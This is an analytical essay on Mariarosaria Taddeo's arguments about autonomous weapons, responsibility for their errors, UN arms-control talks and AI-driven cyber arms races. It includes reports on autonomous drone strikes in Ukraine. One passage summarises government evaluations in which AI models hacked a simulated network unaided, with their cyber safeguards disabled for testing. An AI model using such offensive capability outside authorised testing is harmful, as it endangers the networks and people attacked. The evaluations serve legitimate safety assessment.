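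Failures are also unlikely to be independent from one attack to the next. Human soldiers make different mistakes, but a thousand copies of the same program may all make the same one when the weather changes or an enemy discovers a weakness. Taddeo told the Lords that AI systems make mistakes "very effectively" and on a much larger scale than humans. An average success rate can hide this problem, and it also doesn't distinguish between a missile that lands in an empty field and one that hits a school.

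Taddeo did not say on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast whether she would accept Deverell's weapon. She seems to have agreed with his warning against endless discussion, while adding that armed forces had so far adopted AI faster than the public could debate it. Her criteria would still require evidence that the 99% figures held in actual use, a way to stop the weapon, and an identifiable person to answer for the remaining 3%. She would also want the public to have a say in whether 3% was acceptable. If the weapon was meant to kill people, the argument in her paper on the moral gambit would still count against it.

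That last requirement is the hardest to defend if human soldiers make more mistakes. Suppose good evidence showed that soldiers wrongly attacked civilians in 6% of strikes and the machine did so in 3% of comparable strikes. Refusing the machine to preserve a clearer line of responsibility would then lead to more civilian deaths. Deverell complained that people discuss the risks of acting much more than the risks of not acting, and his complaint is strongest here. Taddeo can fairly ask for the evidence, but if it existed, she would need to explain why responsibility justified the additional deaths.

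Blanchard and colleagues offer a way to make such trade-offs explicit, a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

Weight = (interference with a principle × value of that principle) ÷ (importance of the competing interest × value of that interest)

The principle might be distinction, and the competing interest might be national security. A high result favours protecting the principle. The authors decline to assign numbers, but an invented example shows how the formula works. If the principle and the interest have equal value, an interference of 4 and an importance of 2 give a weight of 2, which favours restricting the weapon. If the state faces defeat and the importance rises to 16, the weight falls to 0.25, and the same weapon looks acceptable.

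This should worry anyone who shares Taddeo's commitment to just war theory, because being close to defeat does not permit a state to attack indiscriminately. The authors could answer that the principle always applies and that they are setting a tolerable risk of error. Even so, governments at war usually consider their situation more desperate, and the formula would then let them impose more risk on civilians.

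### The Ukrainian drone trial

*New Scientist* reported a less hypothetical case on 10 June 2026, a test of fully autonomous drones. Taddeo commented in that report, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The evidence for the test is thin, since it happened only once and the account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), the drones flew to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a given area. The account mentions no footage of the strikes. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the company inferred that the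 autonomous drones had killed them.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the report as unconfirmed in August, and dated the test to around mid-2024. The physical evidence is better for the Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from that attack and several others, and believe they can prove that AI chose the final target. But they are investigating an enemy's weapon, so independent confirmation would be valuable here too.

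Taddeo told France 24 that systems like those in the Ukrainian test "are fully indiscriminate". Such a system, she said in a quote carried by The Guardian Nigeria, "won't be able or won't be designed to discriminate" between a combatant, a child and an old person. If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, her criticism of the design is right, because a machine instructed to attack anything in an area does not distinguish between targets.

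It is less clear whether the attack itself was indiscriminate. A ship's gun cannot distinguish a combatant from a civilian either, and Taddeo accepts that a controlled setting can make such a weapon much safer. Someone defending the test could say that its organisers chose an area where only Russian soldiers were present, which would be relevant by Taddeo's own reasoning about context.

It would not be a complete defence, because a front line is not a controlled environment. Civilians may have stayed behind, and the drones might have met their own side's troops. International humanitarian law also protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and a machine set to attack everything will attack them too. Coyle's treaty would ban the drones simply because they targeted people. Taddeo's approach would also ban this weapon, but might allow a more discriminating one.

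### Policy, law and new law

On the podcast, Taddeo objected that Britain was relying on a policy for military AI, and "a policy is not a law". She said the subject needed proper laws with democratic legitimacy. Deverell replied that the government would say it already had a law, international humanitarian law. He later said that they might disagree about whether new laws were required. She answered that new law was not necessarily needed, except where there were gaps, in areas such as cyber operations. She said the law already existed and the difficulty was applying it to AI.

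These statements are compatible if she means that the principles of humanitarian law are sound but states need binding rules on how to apply them. One such rule might limit how long an autonomous weapon may operate without a new human decision. But any such rule would be new law in the ordinary sense, whether Parliament passed it or states agreed it in a treaty, and Taddeo made this unclear by agreeing so readily with Deverell.

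Her other statements put more weight on binding rules. She told the Lords that voluntary measures are useful for going beyond what the law requires, but that nobody had yet settled what the law requires for autonomous weapons. She also argued that defence needed regulation in an interview with Rossitto, *The AI Act is not a brake but an opportunity*. The title refers to the European Union's AI law, which excludes military uses.

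### What happened at the UN

Whether to apply existing law or make new law became a diplomatic problem in November 2026, when states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which most talks on autonomous weapons have taken place. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority first supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. During the week, the draft changed to say that the agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". That is close to what Taddeo said on the podcast, but many of the states that wanted a treaty saw it as a retreat.

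The text became weaker on the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the main result is undisputed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reported that states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favourably.

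Taddeo explains the years of delay differently. She told the podcast that since 2012 the debate had been split between people who thought autonomous weapons would save soldiers' lives and people who thought they would violate human dignity. She said neither side would look for common ground, so the weapons arrived before the rules. This may explain why the early discussions made so little progress, but it explains the outcome in 2026 less well, because most states had found enough common ground to start negotiating.

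Coyle's explanation in 2023 was more accurate. She told the Lords that the CCW decides by consensus, which gives every member a veto, and that Russia was using its veto. While Russia blocked the talks, other states could keep quiet about their own reluctance. She therefore wanted to move the talks to the UN General Assembly, where every country has a seat and none can block a vote alone. Løvold reaches the same conclusion. Lord Hamilton doubted that a treaty would achieve much without China, Russia and the United States. Coyle answered that she had discussed the subject with diplomats from China, the United States and most NATO countries, and had found a real willingness to work towards regulation. She had already told Lord Fairfax that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions had never been universal, but had still stigmatised those weapons and changed behaviour.

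### Rules that some people will break

The committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, raised the more practical problem that someone might assemble an autonomous weapon in a suburban shed, whereas making plutonium for a nuclear weapon takes large industrial plants that inspectors can find. Taddeo replied that she came from a place with many burglaries, where the police rarely caught the burglars, and "we did not stop locking our doors for that reason". She doubted that a weapon built in a shed could compete with what a state can build. She also asked what the authorities could do if they caught someone building one and no law prohibited it.

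Taddeo's last point is stronger than the analogy with a lock. A treaty mainly restrains the states that sign it, whereas a lock stops a burglar who has agreed to nothing. But a law against private manufacture would give the police grounds to act, just as the laws of war give courts grounds to prosecute crimes that those laws failed to prevent. She made the comparison with the laws of war herself when Lord Fairfax asked about alleged war crimes in Ukraine.

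Enforcement between states would be harder than Taddeo suggested. The Kargu-2 looks the same whether its autonomous functions are on or off, so an inspector could not tell from the outside how its owner intended to use it. Controls on components are also easy to evade. The Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians ran on a small Nvidia computer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

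Much would therefore depend on finding out afterwards what a weapon had done. Taddeo told the Lords she would expect armed forces to keep records that at least made it possible to trace a mistake to a particular weapon, even if nobody could explain why it happened. A treaty could require states to keep such records, but the state under suspicion would usually hold them.

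## AI arms races and the case for common rules

The Geneva talks concern weapons that use physical force. In 2018 Taddeo was more worried about cyberattacks. She and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information who was then her colleague at Oxford, warned of an AI arms race in their *Nature* commentary *Regulate Artificial Intelligence To Avert Cyber Arms Race*. In such a race, states speed up or harden their military use of AI in response to one another.

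Taddeo and Floridi wrote a year after WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks that they linked to North Korea and Russia. They noted that WannaCry alone led British hospitals to cancel more than 19,000 appointments. Governments were already moving beyond passive protection. Since 2012, American strategy had allowed experts to respond to a hacker by breaking into the hacker's system and deleting what they found there.

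### How a cyber exchange might escalate

States often hesitate to answer a cyberattack because they do not know who launched it, since attackers work through other people's computers and use widely available software. Taddeo and Floridi thought AI would weaken this hesitation, because an algorithm can find the source of an attack and neutralise it without anyone identifying the person or state responsible. States could then punish attacks they would once have left unanswered. Their opponents would respond more aggressively, each round would be faster and more aggressive than the last, and the cycle might end in a physical attack. Taddeo and Floridi also feared that nobody could control the knock-on effects of automated counter-attacks, which is the predictability problem applied to networks.

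Whether the damage grows in an exchange of attacks depends on how hard each side hits back. If each response does 20% more damage than the attack it answers, the tenth does about six times as much as the original attack. If each does 20% less, the tenth does only about a tenth as much. AI might compress the ten rounds from weeks into minutes, leaving diplomats no time to intervene, but speed alone would not make the damage grow. Rules on proportionate response would therefore matter more than rules on speed.

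The argument is weakest where it moves from the source of an attack to the state behind it. If a hostile government attacks through a hospital's server, disabling the server stops the attack but harms the hospital. The government loses little, so the counter-attack may neither deter nor provoke it. For two states to enter a cycle of retaliation, each must still believe it knows who its opponent is, and a third state could exploit this by attacking one of them through the other's network.

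Events since 2018 give the warning mixed support. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, which shows that a cyber operation can draw a physical response. But the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, and people, rather than an AI system, ordered the attack. A month later, Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump called off air strikes that he said would have killed about 150 people. The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers, which seems to have been a substitute for physical force.

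### The three remedies

Taddeo and Floridi wanted states to agree on which targets are legitimate and how strongly a state may respond to an attack. They proposed that NATO and the European Union (EU) write guidelines until the UN could reach a wider agreement. They suggested starting with an EU directive that already had criteria for identifying critical infrastructure, such as health systems and water supplies. The same criteria could define what states must not attack.

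They also wanted allies to test their AI systems against one another before deploying them. Their model was a 2016 competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which seven AI systems attacked one another's weaknesses while finding and repairing their own. Allies would have to disclose fatal vulnerabilities in important systems. Such tests would probably make accidents rarer, but they would also make the alliance better at cyber conflict, as intended. Rivals might find it hard to tell the tests from preparations for an attack.

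Finally, they proposed audits, ways to correct mistakes, and an outside authority "with teeth" to decide whether a state had broken the rules and should face economic or political sanctions. Their example of such an authority was the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China can each veto a decision against themselves. Sanctions would also require identifying the attacker. AI supposedly makes that step unnecessary for striking back, so a state could retaliate within seconds, months before a ruling.

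### What happened to the UN talks

The UN process was deadlocked when Taddeo and Floridi wrote their commentary. In 2017 a group of government experts had failed to agree on whether existing law on self-defence, armed conflict and state responsibility should apply in cyberspace. The United States wanted to build on that law, but Cuba, Russia and China objected that doing so would militarise cyberspace. Taddeo and Floridi wrote that it was unclear whether the group would ever meet again.

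The talks recovered better than this suggested. A new expert group agreed on a report in 2021, and a working group open to every UN member continued until 2025. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines the themes and trends of that process in detail. The working group's successor is the Global Mechanism, which the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), describes as a permanent forum for discussion between states. Its first substantive meeting took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, delegates discussed threats, voluntary norms, international law, and a directory that governments can use to contact each other.

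This is much less than Taddeo and Floridi asked for. The UN had already endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure in 2015, so states had some form of red line, but they lacked, and still lack, agreement on exactly where it lies and a way to enforce it. Only 37 states have published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*), which is fewer than one in five UN members.

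Taddeo and Floridi asked cyber negotiators to take account of AI. More recently, *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) also links cyber rules to rules on military AI, and considers what future talks on military AI could learn from the cyber negotiations, including their work on accountability and confidence-building.

### What happened to AI's hacking ability

Taddeo and Floridi's 2018 technical forecast has held up better. They expected AI to make attacks and responses faster, more precise and more disruptive, and to cut the time needed to deal with threats from days or weeks to hours. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in. In April, the best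 result was still a first success against a small, weakly defended network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the network had no security team, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The lack of a security team is a serious limitation, but the disabled safeguards matter less for an arms race because a government building a cyber weapon would not install them.

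In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models have since exceeded that trend. The ability also spreads quickly. The institute found that models anyone can download trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports.

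This creates a problem that the 2018 remedies barely address, because they assume that the dangerous systems belong to states, which can test them with allies and face sanctions for misusing them. A criminal group with a downloaded model does not test it with allies or face those sanctions. Widely shared models also make attribution harder, because attacks by different groups may look alike. The evidence supports the prediction of faster and more capable attacks, but it does not show that automated retaliation leads states to war, because the institute tested an attack on a passive target and the 2018 argument depends on what happens when the target retaliates.

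### From cyberattacks to autonomous weapons

By February 2025, Taddeo had extended her warning from networks to the battlefield. She told Sutcliffe that ready-made devices, easy software, better automation and specialised AI chips had created a "dangerous innovation race" in autonomous weapons. A month later, she said on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that the war in Ukraine was producing vast amounts of battlefield data, and that developers would use it to build AI, speeding up its adoption.

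In the 2018 commentary, the arms race escalates as one state attacks, another retaliates, and both become more aggressive. The race described in the 2025 interview has a different cause. Cheap components make autonomous weapons available to almost anyone who wants them, and the pressure of a war gives people a reason to build them. Rules about legitimate targets could still restrain how armies use such weapons but would do little to slow development, because the same chips and software have ordinary civilian uses.

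Deverell doubted that military AI was moving so fast. He told the podcast that its use in European defence was "pretty minimal" and that much of what people saw was "innovation theatre", demonstrations that seldom led to a purchase. Taddeo replied that the direction mattered more than the current level of use, and that a faster pace would have worried her more.

### Keeping up and slowing down

In the interview where she warned of a dangerous race, Taddeo also called it reckless to discard AI in defence. War is competitive, she said, and a state must "match at least the capabilities of one's opponent" to have a chance of winning. If every state follows this advice, the race continues. It may even speed up, because states keep their best systems secret, which can lead rivals to overestimate each other. If two rivals each try to match an overestimate, both keep advancing even though neither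 wants to lead.

States have sometimes slowed an arms race together without falling behind one another. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships, with equal shares for Britain and the United States, and ended an expensive building race. Battleships are hard to hide, which helped, but the competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Military AI is much harder to count, because two identical drones may run very different programs, and an army can copy the better program onto a thousand more.

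Taddeo's proposals do not include a limit of this kind. Her rules would govern which targets are legitimate, how developers test a system and who is responsible for its mistakes. Mandatory tests would delay each new system somewhat, but the main effect would be to make the race less dangerous. On this reading, her two statements are compatible, because a democracy can buy autonomous drones to match its rival's and still refuse to send them into a city.

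The time needed to write rules is harder to reconcile with the need to match rivals. Taddeo told Sutcliffe that the EU had taken nearly a decade to regulate AI and digital technology in everyday life, and that defence deserved the same rigour, though the process could go faster. On the podcast, she accepted Deverell's warning about endless debate and said that "we don't even have 10 years". A state that must match its rivals in the meantime will field weapons before it has finished writing the rules, which is the order she objects to.

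### Rivals who ignore the rules

In an interview that the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore lists under 1 October 2025, Simona Rossitto raised the usual objection by asking Taddeo whether a defence version of the EU's AI Act would put Europe at a disadvantage against China and Russia. In the newspaper's machine-translated English version, Taddeo answered that "we cannot fight a war with the rules of a dictatorial state". She had told the Lords much the same in 2023, saying that democracies could not let their opponents set the standards and then lower their own to match.

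Both answers rest on her argument that democracies defeat themselves if they violate the rights they are defending. This argument strongly supports a rule against killing civilians, but gives weaker support to one that requires another six months of tests, because a democracy can shorten a test without becoming a dictatorship. Losing a war to an authoritarian state would also end the rights she wants to protect. Michael Walzer, perhaps the most influential modern writer on just war, allowed a narrow exception for such cases in 1977, arguing that a community might override the normal rules in a "supreme emergency", such as the threat of Nazi conquest.

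It is hard for states to keep a rule that a threatening neighbour rejects. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. All five are democracies bordering Russia, which never joined the treaty, and they decided that their security required a weapon they had renounced. Taddeo could call this the mistake she warns against, but anyone who wants democracies to accept strict rules on autonomous weapons has to explain why those states would keep the rules under similar pressure.

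### Trains at the German border

Taddeo also argues that common rules help allies fight together, whatever their enemies do. This argument depends less on moral commitment. She told Rossitto that a few months earlier France had tried to move battalions to Romania for a NATO exercise, but the transport stopped at the German border because French trains were not approved for German lines. She wants to prevent AI from adding to such problems. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, she imagined Italian intelligence officers producing useful information with an AI system that met different security standards from Britain's. British commanders might then be unable to rely on the information in an operation.

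The train example is a strong argument for common technical standards but a weaker one for ethical limits. NATO armies can share rifle cartridges because they agreed on the dimensions, but that agreement doesn't cover whom a soldier may shoot. Allies could similarly agree on data formats for autonomous weapons without adopting any of the safeguards Taddeo wants.

Allies may be unable to use their military systems together if their laws set different ethical standards. If Britain required evidence that a targeting program could distinguish soldiers from civilians, and Italy did not, British forces might have to reject targets chosen by Italian software even if the two countries' computers worked together perfectly. Common rules would remove that obstacle whether they were strict or lax, so the need for interoperability supports having common rules but not Taddeo's in particular.

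In *He who controls the data controls the war*, an opinion article for the same newspaper, Taddeo recommended that Europe start by basing its AI models on principles that the United States, Britain and NATO had already adopted. She also wanted Europe to keep its most sensitive military data away from private companies outside Europe. Those aims may conflict, because American companies supply much of the technology that the allies would need to share. On the podcast, she had criticised the same principles as insufficient because a bank or a hospital could adopt them unchanged and they do not address the use of force.

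### The fear of falling behind

At the Lords hearing, Lord Sarfraz distinguished developing a technology from using it, and warned that Britain could fall behind very quickly if it overregulated development while its adversaries did not "play ball". Taddeo replied that regulation can also create consensus between states, if governments find ways to enforce it and reward those who join. She did not say what the rewards might be, or what Britain should do while its adversaries had not joined.

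Blanchard told the House of Lords committee that "you need brakes on a car to be able to drive it well". He could not think of any military advantage in a weapon that failed to distinguish combatants from civilians. If he were right, a state would lose nothing by banning such weapons, even if no other state did. But five countries have recently decided that landmines are useful, and landmines cannot make that distinction either. A weapon that attacks everything in an area is also simpler to build than one that discriminates, so an army may get it sooner and in larger numbers. Blanchard said he was talking about rules on use, which left Lord Sarfraz's question about development unanswered.

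Deverell's experience of procurement is a better reply to Lord Sarfraz. Deverell told the podcast that officials hesitate to buy AI partly because they do not know what the rules allow or what approvals they need. Clear rules could therefore speed up adoption. Taddeo similarly told Rossitto that regulating civilian technology gives markets certainty and attracts investment, although she agreed that Europe should cut the bureaucracy around regulation. Clear rules answer the fear of falling behind only if they are also simple enough to follow, because a country would still fall behind if meeting them took years.

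Deverell suspected that China had defined autonomous weapons so narrowly because it was developing many systems that fell just short of the definition. He said that if the West fell behind, it might have to accept the will of the Chinese government because it could not risk a war. A democracy could lose its freedom of action this way without a war, and Taddeo's point about fighting honourably does not help a state that is deterred from fighting.

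### Could military AI prevent wars?

Deverell thought people were too ready to assume that AI makes war more likely. He said it might equally deter war if states held back because they could not tolerate the consequences, "as seems to be the case with nuclear weapons". He accepted the risk of escalation but complained that people state escalation as a fact when nobody can check what would have happened otherwise.

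Taddeo answered that she had researched the question, and that nobody can really say what part autonomous weapons will play in decisions to go to war. She almost certainly meant *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022). *Jus ad bellum* is the part of just war theory that concerns whether to go to war. Its conditions include that the harm of the whole war must be proportionate to the good it will achieve, and that war must be a last resort.

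Critics had argued that autonomous weapons would make these conditions easier to violate. With fewer soldiers coming home in body bags, leaders would find war cheaper and easier to sell to the public. Blanchard and Taddeo gave several reasons to doubt that this works as an objection from just war theory:

- Nobody can reliably add up the costs and benefits of future wars, especially when the costs include such different things as deaths and violations of dignity. Each war also affects the length and severity of the next.
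- A weapon can be precise, but proportionality depends on what an army is trying to achieve and at what cost. A very precise weapon can serve a disproportionate war.
- New weapons change what war is. Comparing the number of wars before and after autonomous weapons may therefore not compare like with like.
- The duty to treat war as a last resort remains the same even if a new weapon tempts leaders to ignore it.

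They argued that these two principles are the wrong tools for judging autonomous weapons. They did not conclude that the weapons are acceptable or that fears of a rush to war are misplaced.

This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have calculated the effect on war, but it goes too far as a reply to Deverell, because researchers can find evidence about particular causes even if they can't calculate a total. During the Iranian crisis of 2019, for example, Trump said that killing 150 people would not have been proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone, so the absence of a pilot seems to have made restraint easier. It could also make a leader more willing to send the drone in the first place. Researchers could study both effects across many crises without knowing the moral harm of every future war.

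Deverell's comparison with nuclear weapons has problems. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat that is catastrophic, visible and hard to remove with a surprise attack. Cheap drones are rarely catastrophic, and much of an autonomous weapon's strength lies in software that a state cannot show to its enemies without helping them defeat it. An enemy that underestimates the software may attack anyway. Deverell's complaint about unverifiable claims also applies to the claim that military AI deters war, since nobody can observe a war that was prevented.

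Taddeo's caution also weakens her own earlier warning. If nobody can say how autonomous weapons will affect decisions to go to war, it is hard to be confident that AI-driven cyberattacks will push states towards a physical war. She and Floridi wrote only that the cycle "might" end that way, and a possibility that serious can justify precautions without a forecast. But Deverell can use the same reasoning to argue that the possibility of losing a war, or of failing to deter one, also justifies precautions.
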